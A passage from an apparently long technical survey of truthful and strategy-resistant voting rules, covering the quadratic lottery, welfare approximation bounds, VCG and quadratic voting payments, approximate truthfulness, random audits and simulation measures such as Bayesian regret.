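The weights are 34/64, 15/64 and 15/64, and each average is exactly 41/64. A version of random majority that requires a larger majority, and otherwise tosses a coin, gives the designer nothing new here, because every vote between two candidates is either tied or splits 60–40. The rule behaves like random majority if 60% is enough and like random candidate if it is not.

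To prove that a rule achieves a given ratio, we need its worst case over all electorates. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe an electorate by the shares of the 12 kinds of ballot. Under a single-ballot rule, each candidate's chance of winning and welfare are both linear in these shares. Expected welfare is the sum of the products of the two, so finding the worst electorate is a quadratic program, which they solved symbolically.

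Their best ordinal rule mixes 47.6% random favourite, 46.7% top two and 5.7% random majority. The random majority part depends on the results of the three pairwise votes. Each vote can be won, lost or tied, so they had to solve 27 programs, one for each combination of results. They found the weights by solving the game for a small collection of bad electorates, looking for new electorates that were bad for the resulting rule, adding these to the collection and solving again. A gap remains between 0.616 and 0.641 because the search stopped improving, and neither number has been proven to be the best possible.

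### The quadratic lottery

A rule that uses the middle score can treat a good second choice differently from a worthless one. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen do this with the quadratic lottery, which they take from *Responsive Lotteries* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011). *Social Welfare in Algorithmic Mechanism Design Without Money* (Filos-Ratsikas, 2015) credits it to earlier work by Xavier Freixas. Feige and Tennenholtz wanted to learn people's preferences, for example by offering airline passengers a lottery over seats, rather than to maximise welfare.

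The rule draws a voter at random. If this voter gives the middle candidate a score of α, the candidates win with these probabilities:

- top: (4 − α²)/6
- middle: (1 + 2α)/6
- bottom: (1 − 2α + α²)/6

The three candidates' chances add up to 1 for every α. As α rises from 0 to 1, the top candidate's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the middle candidate's rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and the bottom candidate's falls from 1/6 to 0.

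Suppose the drawn voter's true utility for the middle candidate is α but they report x. Their expected utility is

E(x) = (4 − x²)/6 + α(1 + 2x)/6

Differentiating with respect to x gives

E′(x) = (−2x + 2α)/6 = (α − x)/3

This is positive when x is below α and negative when x is above it, so the honest report x = α is uniquely best. A false report leaves the voter worse off by (α − x)²/6.

Lying about the ranking doesn't help the voter either. Whatever the ballot, the rule gives the reported top candidate at least as good a chance of winning as the middle one, and the middle one at least as good a chance as the bottom one. A voter who reports a false ranking can therefore do at least as well by correcting the order and keeping the same middle score. Once the order is correct, only the score matters, and E(x) shows that the voter should report it honestly.

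The rule works because of the rates at which it exchanges probabilities. When α rises slightly, the middle candidate gains probability, with a share α of the gain coming from the top candidate and 1 − α from the bottom one. By the definition of utility, a voter whose utility for the middle candidate is α is indifferent to this exchange. A voter with a higher utility for that candidate wants α to rise further, and one with a lower utility wants it to fall.

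The exchange is also why the bottom candidate must sometimes win. If the bottom candidate's chance were always 0, the voter would choose whichever score gave the top candidate the largest chance, regardless of α. The quadratic lottery keeps this risk small compared with the one-voter rule that Ehlers and colleagues use as an example. For a middle utility of 0.7, it has a 1.5% chance of electing the bottom candidate, against 27% under their rule.

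Many other formulas would work. In Feige and Tennenholtz's cubic lottery, for example, the probabilities are (6 − 2α³)/8, (1 + 3α²)/8 and (1 − 3α² + 2α³)/8. The quadratic version is easier to analyse.

### How much the scores help

The quadratic lottery alone is not clearly better than the ordinal rules, because its ratio tends to about 0.618 as the number of voters grows. The worst case is an electorate in which a share q of the voters value only A, and the rest split evenly between those who value only B and those who value only C. All the middle scores are close to 0, so the lottery acts like a coin toss between random favourite and random candidate. Its ratio is

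3q/4 + 5/(12q) − 1/2

This is lowest when q is √5/3, or about 75%, where it equals (√5 − 1)/2. The random-candidate half gives too much probability to B and C.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen reduce this waste by using the quadratic lottery with probability 71% and random favourite with probability 29%. This raises the lowest ratio in electorates of this kind from 0.618 to about 0.661. In compromise electorates, where everyone values A at almost 1 but many rank A second, the lowest ratio falls from 0.667 to about 0.660.

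The mixture gives the drawn voter's second choice a 12% chance of winning if the voter considers that candidate almost worthless, and a 36% chance if the voter considers them almost as good as the favourite. The best ordinal single-ballot rule gives the second choice a 26% chance in both cases. The mixture's guarantee of 0.660 is above the ordinal limit of 0.641, so using scores improves the guarantee, even though the mixture looks at only one ballot and an ordinal rule may use them all. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, also finds an advantage for scores under a weaker truthfulness requirement, based on voters' beliefs about each other.

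The published proof of the 0.660 figure is only a sketch, and it has a gap. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen check only middle scores near 0 and 1 because they claim that expected welfare is a concave function of each voter's middle score. This is false for a voter whose least favourite candidate has a higher total than their favourite, so an intermediate score could give a lower ratio. Switching a few voters to intermediate scores does not lower the ratio in the worst electorates described here, so the figure is probably right.

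### The rules on the three-voter example

In the three-voter example, A has a welfare of 2.3, B has 2 and C has 1. Voter 1's middle score is 0.7, and the other two voters' are 0.8. If the quadratic lottery draws voter 1, it elects B with probability 0.585, A with 0.4 and C with 0.015. If it draws voter 2, it elects B with probability 0.56, A with 0.433 and C with 0.007. The probabilities for voter 3 are the same as for voter 2, with B and C exchanged. Averaging over the voters gives A a 42.2% chance, B 38.4% and C 19.4%. The expected welfare is about 1.93, or 84% of A's.

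| Rule | A | B | C | Share of best welfare | Worst-case ratio, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting, sincere ballots | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Random majority | 33% | 67% | 0% | 91% | 0.5 |
| Range voting after voter 1's lie | 0% | 100% | 0% | 87% | no guarantee if voters are strategic |
| Quadratic lottery | 42% | 38% | 19% | 84% | 0.618 |
| 71% quadratic lottery, 29% random favourite | 30% | 47% | 23% | 81% | 0.660 |
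| Best ordinal mixture found | 25% | 51% | 24% | 80% | 0.616 |
| Random candidate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 77% | 0.333 |
| Random favourite | 0% | 67% | 33% | 72% | 0.5 |

Range voting produces higher welfare after a successful manipulation than most of the truthful rules do with honest ballots. This can happen because truthfulness is a condition on voters' incentives and does not directly constrain welfare. Voter 1's lie replaces the best candidate with one who is only 13% worse. The quadratic lottery gives no voter a reason to lie, but almost one time in five it elects C, who is far worse than the others.

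This advantage would be even larger in a big electorate with a single liar. One voter's lie lowers welfare by less than one point if everyone else is sincere. With 3,000 voters and three candidates, the best candidate has a welfare of at least 1,000, so the loss is below 0.1%. A truthful lottery would still elect poor candidates some of the time.

The comparison can reverse when many voters are strategic. In the earlier 51–49 election, the equilibrium that elected B provided only 52% of the best possible welfare, while the quadratic lottery achieves 75% and the 71–29 mixture 68%. A truthful rule is therefore most useful when widespread strategic voting would otherwise produce a bad outcome, but it can easily lose more welfare than it saves when manipulation is rare.

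The order of the rules in the table also has little to do with their guarantees. Random majority does best among the truthful rules listed because B, who is almost as good as A, wins two of the three pairwise votes.

### Why no truthful rule reaches 0.94

The same three voters also help limit the share of the best welfare that any truthful rule can guarantee, even one that combines everyone's scores. Their profile alone is not enough to prove such a limit, because a rule that always elects A is truthful and achieves the maximum welfare on it. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen therefore compare it with a second profile that differs only in voter 1's utility for A, which is almost 0. B is the best candidate in the second profile, with a welfare of 2, compared with about 1.6 for A and 1 for C.

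Suppose that a truthful rule has a ratio of at least 0.94.

1. On the original profile, expected welfare must be at least 0.94 × 2.3 = 2.162. The candidates other than A have a welfare of at most 2, so A must win with probability at least 0.54.
2. Voter 1 values A at 0.7 and nobody above 1. Their expected utility from an honest ballot is therefore at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.
3. Let a, b and c be the candidates' chances of winning if voter 1 reports a utility of almost 0 for A. The original voter 1 must not gain from this report, so 0.7a + b ≤ 0.838.
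4. The report could also be honest, in which case the rule must provide at least 94% of B's welfare. This gives 1.6a + 2b + c ≥ 1.88.
5. Subtracting the inequality in step 3 from the one in step 4 gives 0.9a + b + c ≥ 1.042. But a, b and c add up to 1, so this is impossible.

The rule receives the same scores whether voter 1 is lying or really dislikes A. To do well on the second profile, it must usually elect B when voter 1 gives A a low score. This gives voter 1 in the original profile a reason to score A low, unless the rule already gives B a good chance there, even though A is better.

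Copying the voters extends the result to large electorates, and adding candidates whom everyone values at almost 0 extends it to more than three candidates.

This argument can give a tighter limit than 0.94. If we write r for the ratio, the last step becomes 0.9a + b + c ≥ 4.3r − 3, so r is at most 40/43, or about 0.930. If we raise voter 2's and voter 3's utilities for A from 0.8 to 0.85, the same steps give a + b + c ≥ 3.8r − 2.5, which lowers the limit to 35/38, or about 0.921.

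### What might lie between 0.66 and 0.94

For single-ballot rules, the published upper limit of 0.75 comes from two voters with opposite favourites who both value A at almost 1. If the rule treats the candidates alike, A cannot be more likely to win than the drawn voter's favourite, so A wins at most half the time. Each of the other candidates has half of A's welfare, which gives a ratio of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

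The majority electorate appears to give a slightly tighter upper limit. Suppose 58% of voters value only A, 21% only B and 21% only C, and B's and C's supporters rank A last. Random favourite is the best single-ballot rule here, with a ratio of 0.732. The best single-ballot rule for three candidates therefore has a ratio between 0.660 and 0.732.

Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid social choice*, provide a tool that could narrow this range. They study a sale in which an expert has preferences over three options: selling to one bidder, selling to the other, or not selling. For a lottery that depends only on the expert's ballot, let f(x) be the middle option's chance of winning when its score is x, and g(x) the top option's chance. The lottery is truthful if and only if f never falls as x rises,

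g(x) = g(0) − x f(x) + ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt

and no option can ever have a better chance in a lower position on the ballot than in a higher one, whatever the scores. Designing the lottery therefore comes down to choosing g(0) and one non-decreasing function.

In their setting, the best ordinal rule guarantees 2/3 of the maximum welfare, while the best rule that uses only the expert's scores guarantees about 73%. The best lottery's probabilities stay constant until the middle score reaches about 0.23, then follow an exponential curve rather than a quadratic one. Their welfare measure includes the bidders' values, so the numbers do not carry over to elections. Still, the results suggest the quadratic lottery may not be the best choice for an election either.

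Much less is known about rules that combine several voters' scores. One truthful example draws a candidate at random and then holds the kind of majority vote described earlier, between electing that candidate and tossing a coin to choose between the other two. In the three-voter example, this rule elects A and B with probability 1/2 each, which gives 93% of the best welfare.

However, its worst case is poor. Suppose 49% of voters value only A, and the rest split evenly between B and C but value A at 0.49. Every candidate then loses the vote against the coin toss, so all three win equally often. The ratio is only 0.56, because A has almost three times the welfare of each rival. Mixing this rule with others might still guarantee more than 0.660.

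No later work appears to have narrowed the range for truthful rules in general. Filos-Ratsikas still gave it as 0.660 to 0.940 in 2015, and Lee's follow-up deals only with how the ratio falls as the number of candidates grows. In 2018 Caragiannis and colleagues still called a general characterisation of cardinal voting rules "elusive".

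## Payments, beliefs and approximate truthfulness

The limit of 0.94 applies when voters never pay money, honesty must be best against every possible set of other ballots, and even a tiny gain from lying is unacceptable. A designer who drops one of these requirements can get much closer to the welfare of honest range voting, but each change has drawbacks.

### Charging voters for their influence

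Voter 1's lie under range voting costs the others 0.6 in utility, but voter 1 bears none of that cost. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a system of payments that removes this temptation. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, voters report how much money each candidate's victory is worth to them, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Each voter then pays for the harm their ballot does to everyone else. If T(j) is the sum of the other voters' reported values for candidate j, and w is the winner, the voter pays

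(highest value of T(j) over all candidates j) − T(w)

A voter whose ballot doesn't change the winner pays nothing. The rule assumes that a voter's overall utility is the winner's value to that voter minus the payment, which economists call quasilinear utility.

Suppose the utilities in the three-voter example are amounts of money. A wins with 2.3. The table shows the totals without each voter.

| Voter left out | A | B | C | Voter's payment |
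|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only voter 3 changes the winner, from B to A. This lowers the other two voters' combined value by 0.5, so voter 3 pays 0.5 and keeps 0.3 of the 0.8 that A is worth to them. If voter 1 falsely reports 0 for A, B wins, but voter 1 pays 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and is left with 0.4, compared with 0.7 from an honest ballot.

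The same reasoning works for any election. A voter ends up with their true value for w, plus T(w), minus the highest T(j). The voter's ballot cannot affect the last term, and the first two add up to the total welfare if we treat the others' scores as true. An honest ballot makes the rule maximise this sum. The scores also need no upper limit, because a voter who claims an enormous value may have to pay for it.

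In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that payments make few other rules truthful. Suppose there are at least three candidates, each of whom can win, and voters may have any values at all. A deterministic rule can then be truthful with suitable payments only if it elects the candidate with the highest value of

w₁u₁(j) + w₂u₂(j) + … + wₙuₙ(j) + cⱼ

The weights w are non-negative and not all zero, and cⱼ is a fixed bonus for candidate j. Dictatorship gives all the weight to one voter. If the rule must treat all voters and all candidates alike, only the plain sum remains, apart from ties. For example, no payments could make a rule based on median values truthful. Roberts' theorem therefore supports adding up values, as range voting does, but only if voters can pay and money measures what matters.

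### Problems with the payments

Money is a poor measure of welfare when voters differ in wealth. If voter 3 is poorer and would pay only half as much for the same benefits, A's total falls to 1.9 and B wins with 2. Quasilinear utility also assumes that paying doesn't change how much a voter values the candidates, which is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. In the earlier road example, the resident keeps the house under VCG but must pay 2, which they may not have.

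The revenue creates another difficulty. If nobody receives voter 3's 0.5, the voters' combined net benefit is 1.8, less than the 2 they would get if range voting elected B after voter 1's lie. But if voters 1 and 2 share the payment equally, voter 1 can gain by reporting 0.41 for A instead of 0.7. A still wins, by 2.01 to 2, but voter 3 pays 0.79, and voter 1's share rises from 0.25 to 0.395. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) describes how to avoid this by ignoring one person's preferences and giving that person all the money. In a large group, leaving out one ballot rarely changes the winner, but voters must still be able to afford large payments.

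Collusion is probably a more serious problem. If voters 1 and 2 both report 0 for A, B wins with 2 points, against 1 for C and 0.8 for A. Neither pays anything, because B would still tie for first place if either ballot were removed. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, describe VCG as extremely sensitive to collusion by even a very small group. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, point out that it also has very bad equilibria. If voters 1 and 2 both absurdly claim that C is worth 10 to them and the other options are worth nothing, C wins, and neither voter can afford to change the result alone.

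### Quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl propose a simpler payment system, quadratic voting, for choosing between two options. A voter may buy any number of votes, v, for one option at a price of v². Each additional vote therefore costs more than the last, and ten votes cost 100 in total.

Suppose each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by p, and its victory is worth u more to the voter than the alternative. A voter who buys v votes at a cost of v² has an expected net gain of puv − v², which is largest when v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, voters buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the option with the higher total welfare wins. In a choice between A and B, the three voters have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 at stake. Voter 3 buys more votes for A than the other two together buy for B, so A wins even though a majority prefers B.

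Other prices don't have this property. If v votes cost v³, voters buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes, and B wins by 0.99 to 0.89. If v votes cost v^1.5, voters buy in proportion to the square of their stakes, so one person with 2 at stake outvotes three people with 1 each. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always gives the right result when voters agree on p.

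But voters don't all have the same p, because buying votes changes how close the election is. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study N voters who draw their values independently from a known distribution. In their model, the result changes smoothly from one option to the other when the vote is nearly tied. If the average voter prefers one side, most people buy on the order of 1/N votes each, so the total stays near a constant however large the electorate is. A single person with an extreme value on the losing side may then find it worth buying enough votes to reverse the result. In equilibrium, such an extremist appears with probability of only about 1/N, so the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as N grows.

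Voters can spend "voice credits" instead of money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proposal by Posner and Stephanopoulos to give everybody the same number of credits, so that wealth no longer matters. In 2019, the Democratic caucus in Colorado's House of Representatives used such credits to help allocate $40 million among proposals. However, credits bring back the problem of normalisation. They measure how much a voter cares about one issue compared with the others they could spend credits on, and somebody with a lot at stake on every issue gets no more credits than anyone else.

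Quadratic prices also reward groups that coordinate. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but two people who buy five each pay only 50 between them.

### More than two candidates

The simplest extension of quadratic voting lets people divide their votes among several candidates. Eguia and colleagues explain why this fails. If voters expect a race between two candidates, votes for anyone else seem wasted, so voters buy votes only for the front-runner they prefer. Any two candidates can become the front-runners in this way, even if a third is better for society.

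Their solution is to allow negative votes. A voter who casts *a* votes for or against a candidate pays *ca*², where *c* is a constant, and the other voters share the money equally. Candidate *k* wins with probability proportional to e^Vₖ, where Vₖ is the votes for *k* minus the votes against. With three candidates and a large group of voters, the candidate whom voters value least on average ends up with a negative total, and the one they value most ends up with a positive total. The worst candidate's chance of winning then becomes negligible, so voters compare the middle candidate mainly with the best one, and the middle candidate's total turns negative too.

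Eguia and colleagues prove that the best candidate's probability of winning approaches 1 in every symmetric equilibrium as the group grows, while each person's payment approaches zero. The proof assumes that voters draw their values independently from the same distribution and that the candidates' average values differ. They warn that the result may fail in small groups, when preferences are correlated, or when voters collude. They don't recommend the mechanism as a democracy's main way of making ideological choices, partly because their analysis leaves out wealth effects.

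Monroe and Waggoner give guarantees for groups of a fixed size. Let T be the better option's total value divided by the largest value any one person has for an option. With two options and a suitable c, the mechanism achieves at least 1 − (2/T)^(2/5) of the best possible welfare in any equilibrium where voters don't randomise their ballots. This share is 92% when T is 1,000 and 99.5% when T is a million. With m options they can prove only a share of 1/m, which is no better than choosing an option at random guarantees.

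Small groups can do badly in practice as well as in theory. Solving Monroe and Waggoner's equilibrium conditions for the three-voter example, with c = 1/2, gives A a 39% chance of winning, B 35% and C 26%. Expected welfare is 81% of A's, compared with 77% for a random candidate and 84% for the quadratic lottery, which needs no payments.

### Honesty on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, proposed another way to deal with the revenue from VCG, which is to charge each voter for the harm their ballot is expected to do to the others instead of the actual harm. The payments can then go back to the voters without distorting their incentives. However, whoever calculates the payments must know what the voters believe about each other, and those beliefs may change with every decision.

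Honesty is then best only on average. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if an honest ballot maximises each voter's expected utility, given their beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming that the others are honest:

E[uᵢ(J(uᵢ, r))] ≥ E[uᵢ(J(v, r))] for every false report v

This is like the earlier definition of truthfulness, except that the expectation now covers the other ballots r as well as any random draws. A lie may therefore help the voter for some values of r, as long as it doesn't help on average.

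Kim applies this condition to elections without payments, with at least three candidates and voters whose preferences are independent. If all the candidates look alike before anyone votes, almost every Pareto-efficient rule based on rankings is incentive compatible. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter who thinks all near-ties are equally likely does best to give the most points to their favorite candidate, whereas a voter who has seen a poll can gain by ranking a strong rival last.

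Kim then constructs an incentive-compatible rule that uses scores and has higher expected welfare than any ordinal rule. A rule for three candidates illustrates how this is possible. Each ballot gives the favourite 1 point and the least favourite 0. The middle candidate gets 1/4 of a point if the voter's reported utility for them is below 1/2, and 3/4 otherwise. In a large electorate with equally likely near-ties, extra points for the middle candidate help the voter exactly when that candidate's utility is above 1/2, so the rule chooses the middle score the voter would want. Roger Myerson has studied such rules, with two permitted middle scores, under the name (A, B)-scoring rules.

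To see the size of the gain, suppose 10,000 voters have independent random rankings, with middle utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A normal approximation gives the following values for the winner's expected welfare.

| Rule | Expected welfare | Share of the possible gain over a random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, sincere ballots | 5,044.6 | 100% |
| Middle scores of 1/4 and 3/4 | 5,044.0 | 98.7% |
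| Approval voting, approving utilities above 1/2 | 5,042.8 | 95.9% |
| Borda count | 5,042.3 | 94.9% |
| Random candidate | 5,000 | 0% |

The Borda count is the best possible ordinal rule here, because a voter's average utility for their second choice is 1/2. The two middle scores recover about three-quarters of what the Borda count loses compared with honest range voting. But this amounts to less than 2 points out of 5,000, because all the candidates are almost equally good when so many voters have independent preferences.

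The rule also relies on beliefs that a poll can easily change. Suppose a poll makes a near-tie between a voter's top two candidates ten times as likely as one between their bottom two. The voter then wants the middle candidate to get 3/4 only if that candidate's utility is above 10/11. A voter whose utility for the middle candidate is between 1/2 and 10/11 therefore has a reason to lie. Public elections normally have published polls, so Kim's assumption fits a committee choosing among unfamiliar options better than it fits a presidential race.

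With two options, scores are usually less useful. All the supporters of an option want to maximise its chance of winning, however strongly they feel, so a rule cannot reward them for reporting a weak preference. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, find exceptions when a rule must treat everyone alike but the voters' values come from different distributions. A majority rule is always best with two voters, but with three or more, a rule that uses the strength of preferences can sometimes do better than any ordinal rule.

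### Room for compromise

Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith showed in 2014 that relying on voters' beliefs can also improve on random dictatorship, even when the designer doesn't know those beliefs. In their mechanism, each voter submits a ranking and a list of acceptable candidates, and then one voter is drawn at random. If any candidates are on every list, the one that the drawn voter ranks highest among them wins. Otherwise, the drawn voter's favourite wins.

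Random favourite gives the three voters in the running example expected utilities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. All of them would rather have A for certain, which is worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 to them. If each lists A and their favourite, A is the only candidate on every list and wins. Nobody gains by removing A from their list, because the winner would then be chosen by random favourite. The mechanism therefore has an equilibrium with the best possible welfare, which no truthful and unanimous rule can achieve here.

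Voters cannot expect to do worse than under random dictatorship, because they can always list only their favourite. Either everyone accepts that candidate, who then wins, or the mechanism draws a dictator at random. A voter may still regret a compromise after learning the others' preferences, so the improvement applies only to expected utility. The improvement is also fragile in a large electorate, because one person who refuses to compromise can block an agreement among everyone else.

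### Allowing small gains from lying

A mechanism is ε-truthful if no voter can gain more than ε by lying, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. Range voting is far from ε-truthful for small ε, because a voter who knows of a near-tie may gain almost 1. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) shows how to make any deterministic rule ε-truthful by adding a little randomness.

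For each candidate j, let d(j) be the smallest number of ballots one would have to change to make j win under the original rule. The winner has d = 0. With k candidates, their mechanism elects j with probability proportional to

max(1 − ξd(j), 0), where ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε))

Changing one ballot changes each d(j) by at most 1, so it can shift the probabilities only slightly. Any candidate with d(j) of at least 1/ξ has no chance of winning.

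Birrell and Pass state their result for rankings, but the argument works equally well for scores. With three candidates and ε = 0.001, 1/ξ is about 12,000. Changing one range ballot can narrow the gap between two candidates by at most 2 points, so the mechanism never elects a candidate who trails the leader by more than about 24,000 points. With 100 million voters, the best candidate has a welfare of at least 33 million, so the loss is below 0.1% if the ballots are honest.

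Allowing a very small chance of a larger error can reduce the margin further. One way is to elect each candidate j with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(−d(j)/2), where d(j) is the number of ballots that would have to change for j to win. With three candidates and ε = 0.005, the chance of electing someone who would have needed more than 5,000 changed ballots is below 0.00001.

These guarantees are of little use in small electorates. With 100 voters and the same ε, this second mechanism elects a unanimous favourite under plurality voting only about 36% of the time, because changing about 50 ballots would be enough to make another candidate win. Collusion is a problem even in large electorates. To limit the combined gain of every group of t voters to ε, Birrell and Pass need a margin about t² times as large. For groups of 100 and ε = 0.001, that margin is 120 million ballots, more than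 the whole electorate in the example.

Bhaskar and Ghosh apply the same idea directly to welfare. For any δ between 0 and 1, they give a δ-truthful mechanism with distortion close to 1, whereas exactly truthful rules have distortion of at least order √m under unit-sum. The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar developed to protect private data, shows how this is possible. It elects candidate j with probability proportional to e^(ηW(j)), where W(j) is the candidate's total score. One ballot can multiply or divide any candidate's probability by at most e^(2η), so lying gains a voter at most e^(2η) − 1. With honest ballots, the expected welfare is at most (ln m)/η below the maximum.

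For δ = 0.01, η is about 0.005, and with three candidates the loss is at most 221 points. This bound is 0.7% of the best possible welfare when there are 100,000 voters, but two-thirds of it when there are only 1,000.

### How small is a small gain?

A gain of 0.01 is large relative to the value of a single vote in a large election. Smith estimates that in a two-candidate toss-up with a million voters, no ballot, honest or strategic, can be worth more than about 0.0006 to a voter. Ordinary range voting would therefore pass a test that allowed an expected gain of 0.001, even though voters would still have an incentive to exaggerate.

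The exponential mechanism has the same weakness. When η is small, a voter's expected gain from the scores x(j) is approximately

η Σ pⱼ (uⱼ − ū) x(j)

Here pⱼ is candidate j's current chance of winning, and ū is the voter's expected utility. The expression is linear in the scores, so the voter does best by giving 1 to every candidate whose utility exceeds ū and 0 to the rest, much as under range voting. Suppose A and B each have about a 50% chance of winning. With η = 0.005, voter 1's sincere ballot is worth about 0.00011 and the strategic ballot about 0.00038. The strategic ballot is worth more than three times as much, but the difference is far below the permitted 0.01.

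Many small lies can also add up to a bad result. In 1,000 copies of the 51–49 electorate, the ballots of the bad equilibrium give B a lead of 2,000 points. They are still an equilibrium under the exponential mechanism, which almost certainly elects B and so loses nearly half the possible welfare. The guarantee of distortion close to 1 applies to honest ballots, and a small δ does not ensure that voters will cast them.

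Birrell and Pass argue that people may not bother to lie for a tiny gain, because lying feels wrong or because finding a good lie takes effort. The first reason is plausible, but it would keep many people honest under ordinary range voting too. The second is weak for scored ballots, since following the leader rule takes almost no effort. Their mechanism is more useful against a voter who knows the race is nearly tied, since it limits that voter's gain as well.

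Requiring a much smaller ε doesn't help when voters submit rankings. Birrell and Pass prove that if ε is below 1/(nk³), every ε-truthful ordinal rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. They prove this by adding to the rule a small chance of drawing one voter and favouring the candidates that voter ranks highly. This penalises lying by at least ε, which makes the combined rule exactly truthful, so Gibbard's theorem applies.

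### Random checks on voters

Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, use a similar penalty to encourage honesty. They compare it to tax audits, which can deter evasion even when rare. Their mechanism uses an ordinary voting rule with probability 1 − q. With probability q, it instead draws one voter at random and chooses the outcome in a way that makes honesty that voter's best strategy.

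The check depends on the type of ballot:

- For rankings, it draws two candidates and elects the one that the voter ranks higher.
- For approval ballots, it draws one candidate. If the voter approves that candidate, the candidate wins, and otherwise a second random draw decides. Voters therefore do best to approve exactly those candidates they value above the average.
- For scores, it offers the voter a choice between two lotteries, which it makes using the submitted ballot. The voter's preferences over a fine enough grid of such lotteries reveal their utilities to within any chosen error.

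Let τ be the highest probability any voter gives to a near-tie, meaning a set of ballots for which one voter could change the winner. A lie in the ordinary election gains at most τ on average. Each voter faces a check with probability q/n, so the average penalty for lying is of order q/n. To deter lying, q must be much larger than nτ, but it must also approach zero so that the ordinary rule nearly always decides the election. Núñez and Pivato therefore need nτ to approach zero as the electorate grows, which lets them set q to √(nτ). In the limit, nearly all voters are honest. With scores, voters may still misreport slightly, and the result may be one that slightly different utilities would produce.

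For three candidates, the quadratic lottery can serve as the check. Suppose there are a million voters and the check runs with probability q = 1%. If voter 1 reports 0 for A instead of 0.7 and the check draws that ballot, voter 1 loses 0.7²/6, or about 0.08. This happens with probability 1 in 100 million, so the expected loss is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Voter 1 gains 0.3 if the lie makes B win instead of A, so lying is unprofitable only if the chance of changing the winner this way is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The checks reduce welfare only a little, since they run just 1% of the time.

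Smith's figures for two candidates give a rough idea of when this works. If voters know that support is split 51 to 49, checks easily deter the lie because a vote is so unlikely to matter. In an exact toss-up, the lie is well worth the risk. If voters consider every division of support equally likely, the chance of a vote mattering is one in a million in this example, and the lie is still worth the risk. For checks alone to deter it, q would have to be about 79%, whatever the size of the electorate.

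Núñez and Pivato's condition that nτ approaches zero is therefore stronger than it looks. In their main example, voters are confident that no two candidates will be close. Another example, meant to cover herding, lets voters expect a tie on average but requires the spread of the gap between two candidates' totals to grow faster than n. This is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1, because the gap cannot exceed n.

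Random checks can still be valuable in elections that are not close. In a million-voter version of the 51–49 electorate, the bad equilibrium gives B a lead of 20,000 points. If B's supporters are sure of this lead, they gain nothing by giving A 0 and would lose a little if a check drew their ballot, so each should raise A's score to the honest 0.99. Once they all do, A wins by a wide margin, and nobody has a reason to go back to lying.

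## Simulations and experiments with honest and strategic voters

Payments, lotteries and random checks are all meant to prevent the harm that dishonest ballots do, but each has drawbacks. Whether they are worth using depends on how much harm there would otherwise be, and worst-case ratios are a poor guide to that. Several researchers have therefore simulated many elections and averaged the results, while others have asked real people to score real candidates.

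### Measuring the average loss

Smith's 2000 paper compares voting rules by their Bayesian regret. The computer gives every voter a utility for every candidate, fills in the ballots according to a fixed strategy and applies the rule. The regret in that election is the best candidate's welfare minus the winner's, and the Bayesian regret is the average over many elections:

BR = E[W(best candidate) − W(winner)]

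Regret is measured in units of utility and grows with the number of voters, which makes it awkward to compare across studies. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) turns it into a percentage:

VSE = 1 − BR(rule) / BR(random candidate)

A rule scores 100% if it always elects the best candidate and 0% if it picks a candidate at random. Robert Weber introduced essentially the same measure in the 1970s, and Samuel Merrill later called it social utility efficiency.

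Unlike the approximation ratio, VSE measures average rather than worst-case performance, and it counts only welfare above what a random candidate would provide on average. In the three-voter example, B provides 87% of A's welfare. But a random candidate provides 1.77 on average, so electing B gains only 0.23 out of a possible 0.53, or 44%.

### Smith's simulation

Smith compared 31 systems. Some were the same rule with a different voter strategy, and a few, such as always electing the worst candidate, were included only to show the scale. The elections had two to five candidates and 5 to 200 voters.

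Smith generated utilities in six ways. In the simplest, every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In four others, voters and candidates have random positions between −1 and 1 on one to four issues, and a voter's utility for a candidate is the sum of the products of their positions, plus a random term. The sixth draws independent utilities from a normal distribution, which the issue model approaches as the number of issues grows. Together these choices give 144 settings, and he ran between 666,666 and 20 million elections for each.

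Range voting had the lowest regret in every setting, whether voters were honest or strategic. Plurality's regret was 3 to 10 times that of range voting with honest voters and 2.3 to 3.0 times with strategic voters.

The table gives the VSE for two of the five-candidate settings. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* converts many of Smith's figures in the same way. Instant-runoff voting, also called Hare, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place rankings. The Condorcet method in the table elects the candidate who needs the fewest reversed preferences to beat every rival.

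| Rule | Random utilities, 20 voters: honest | Strategic | Two issues, 50 voters: honest | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 96.7% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Borda count | 91.3% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 51.8% |
| Approval voting | 86.3% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
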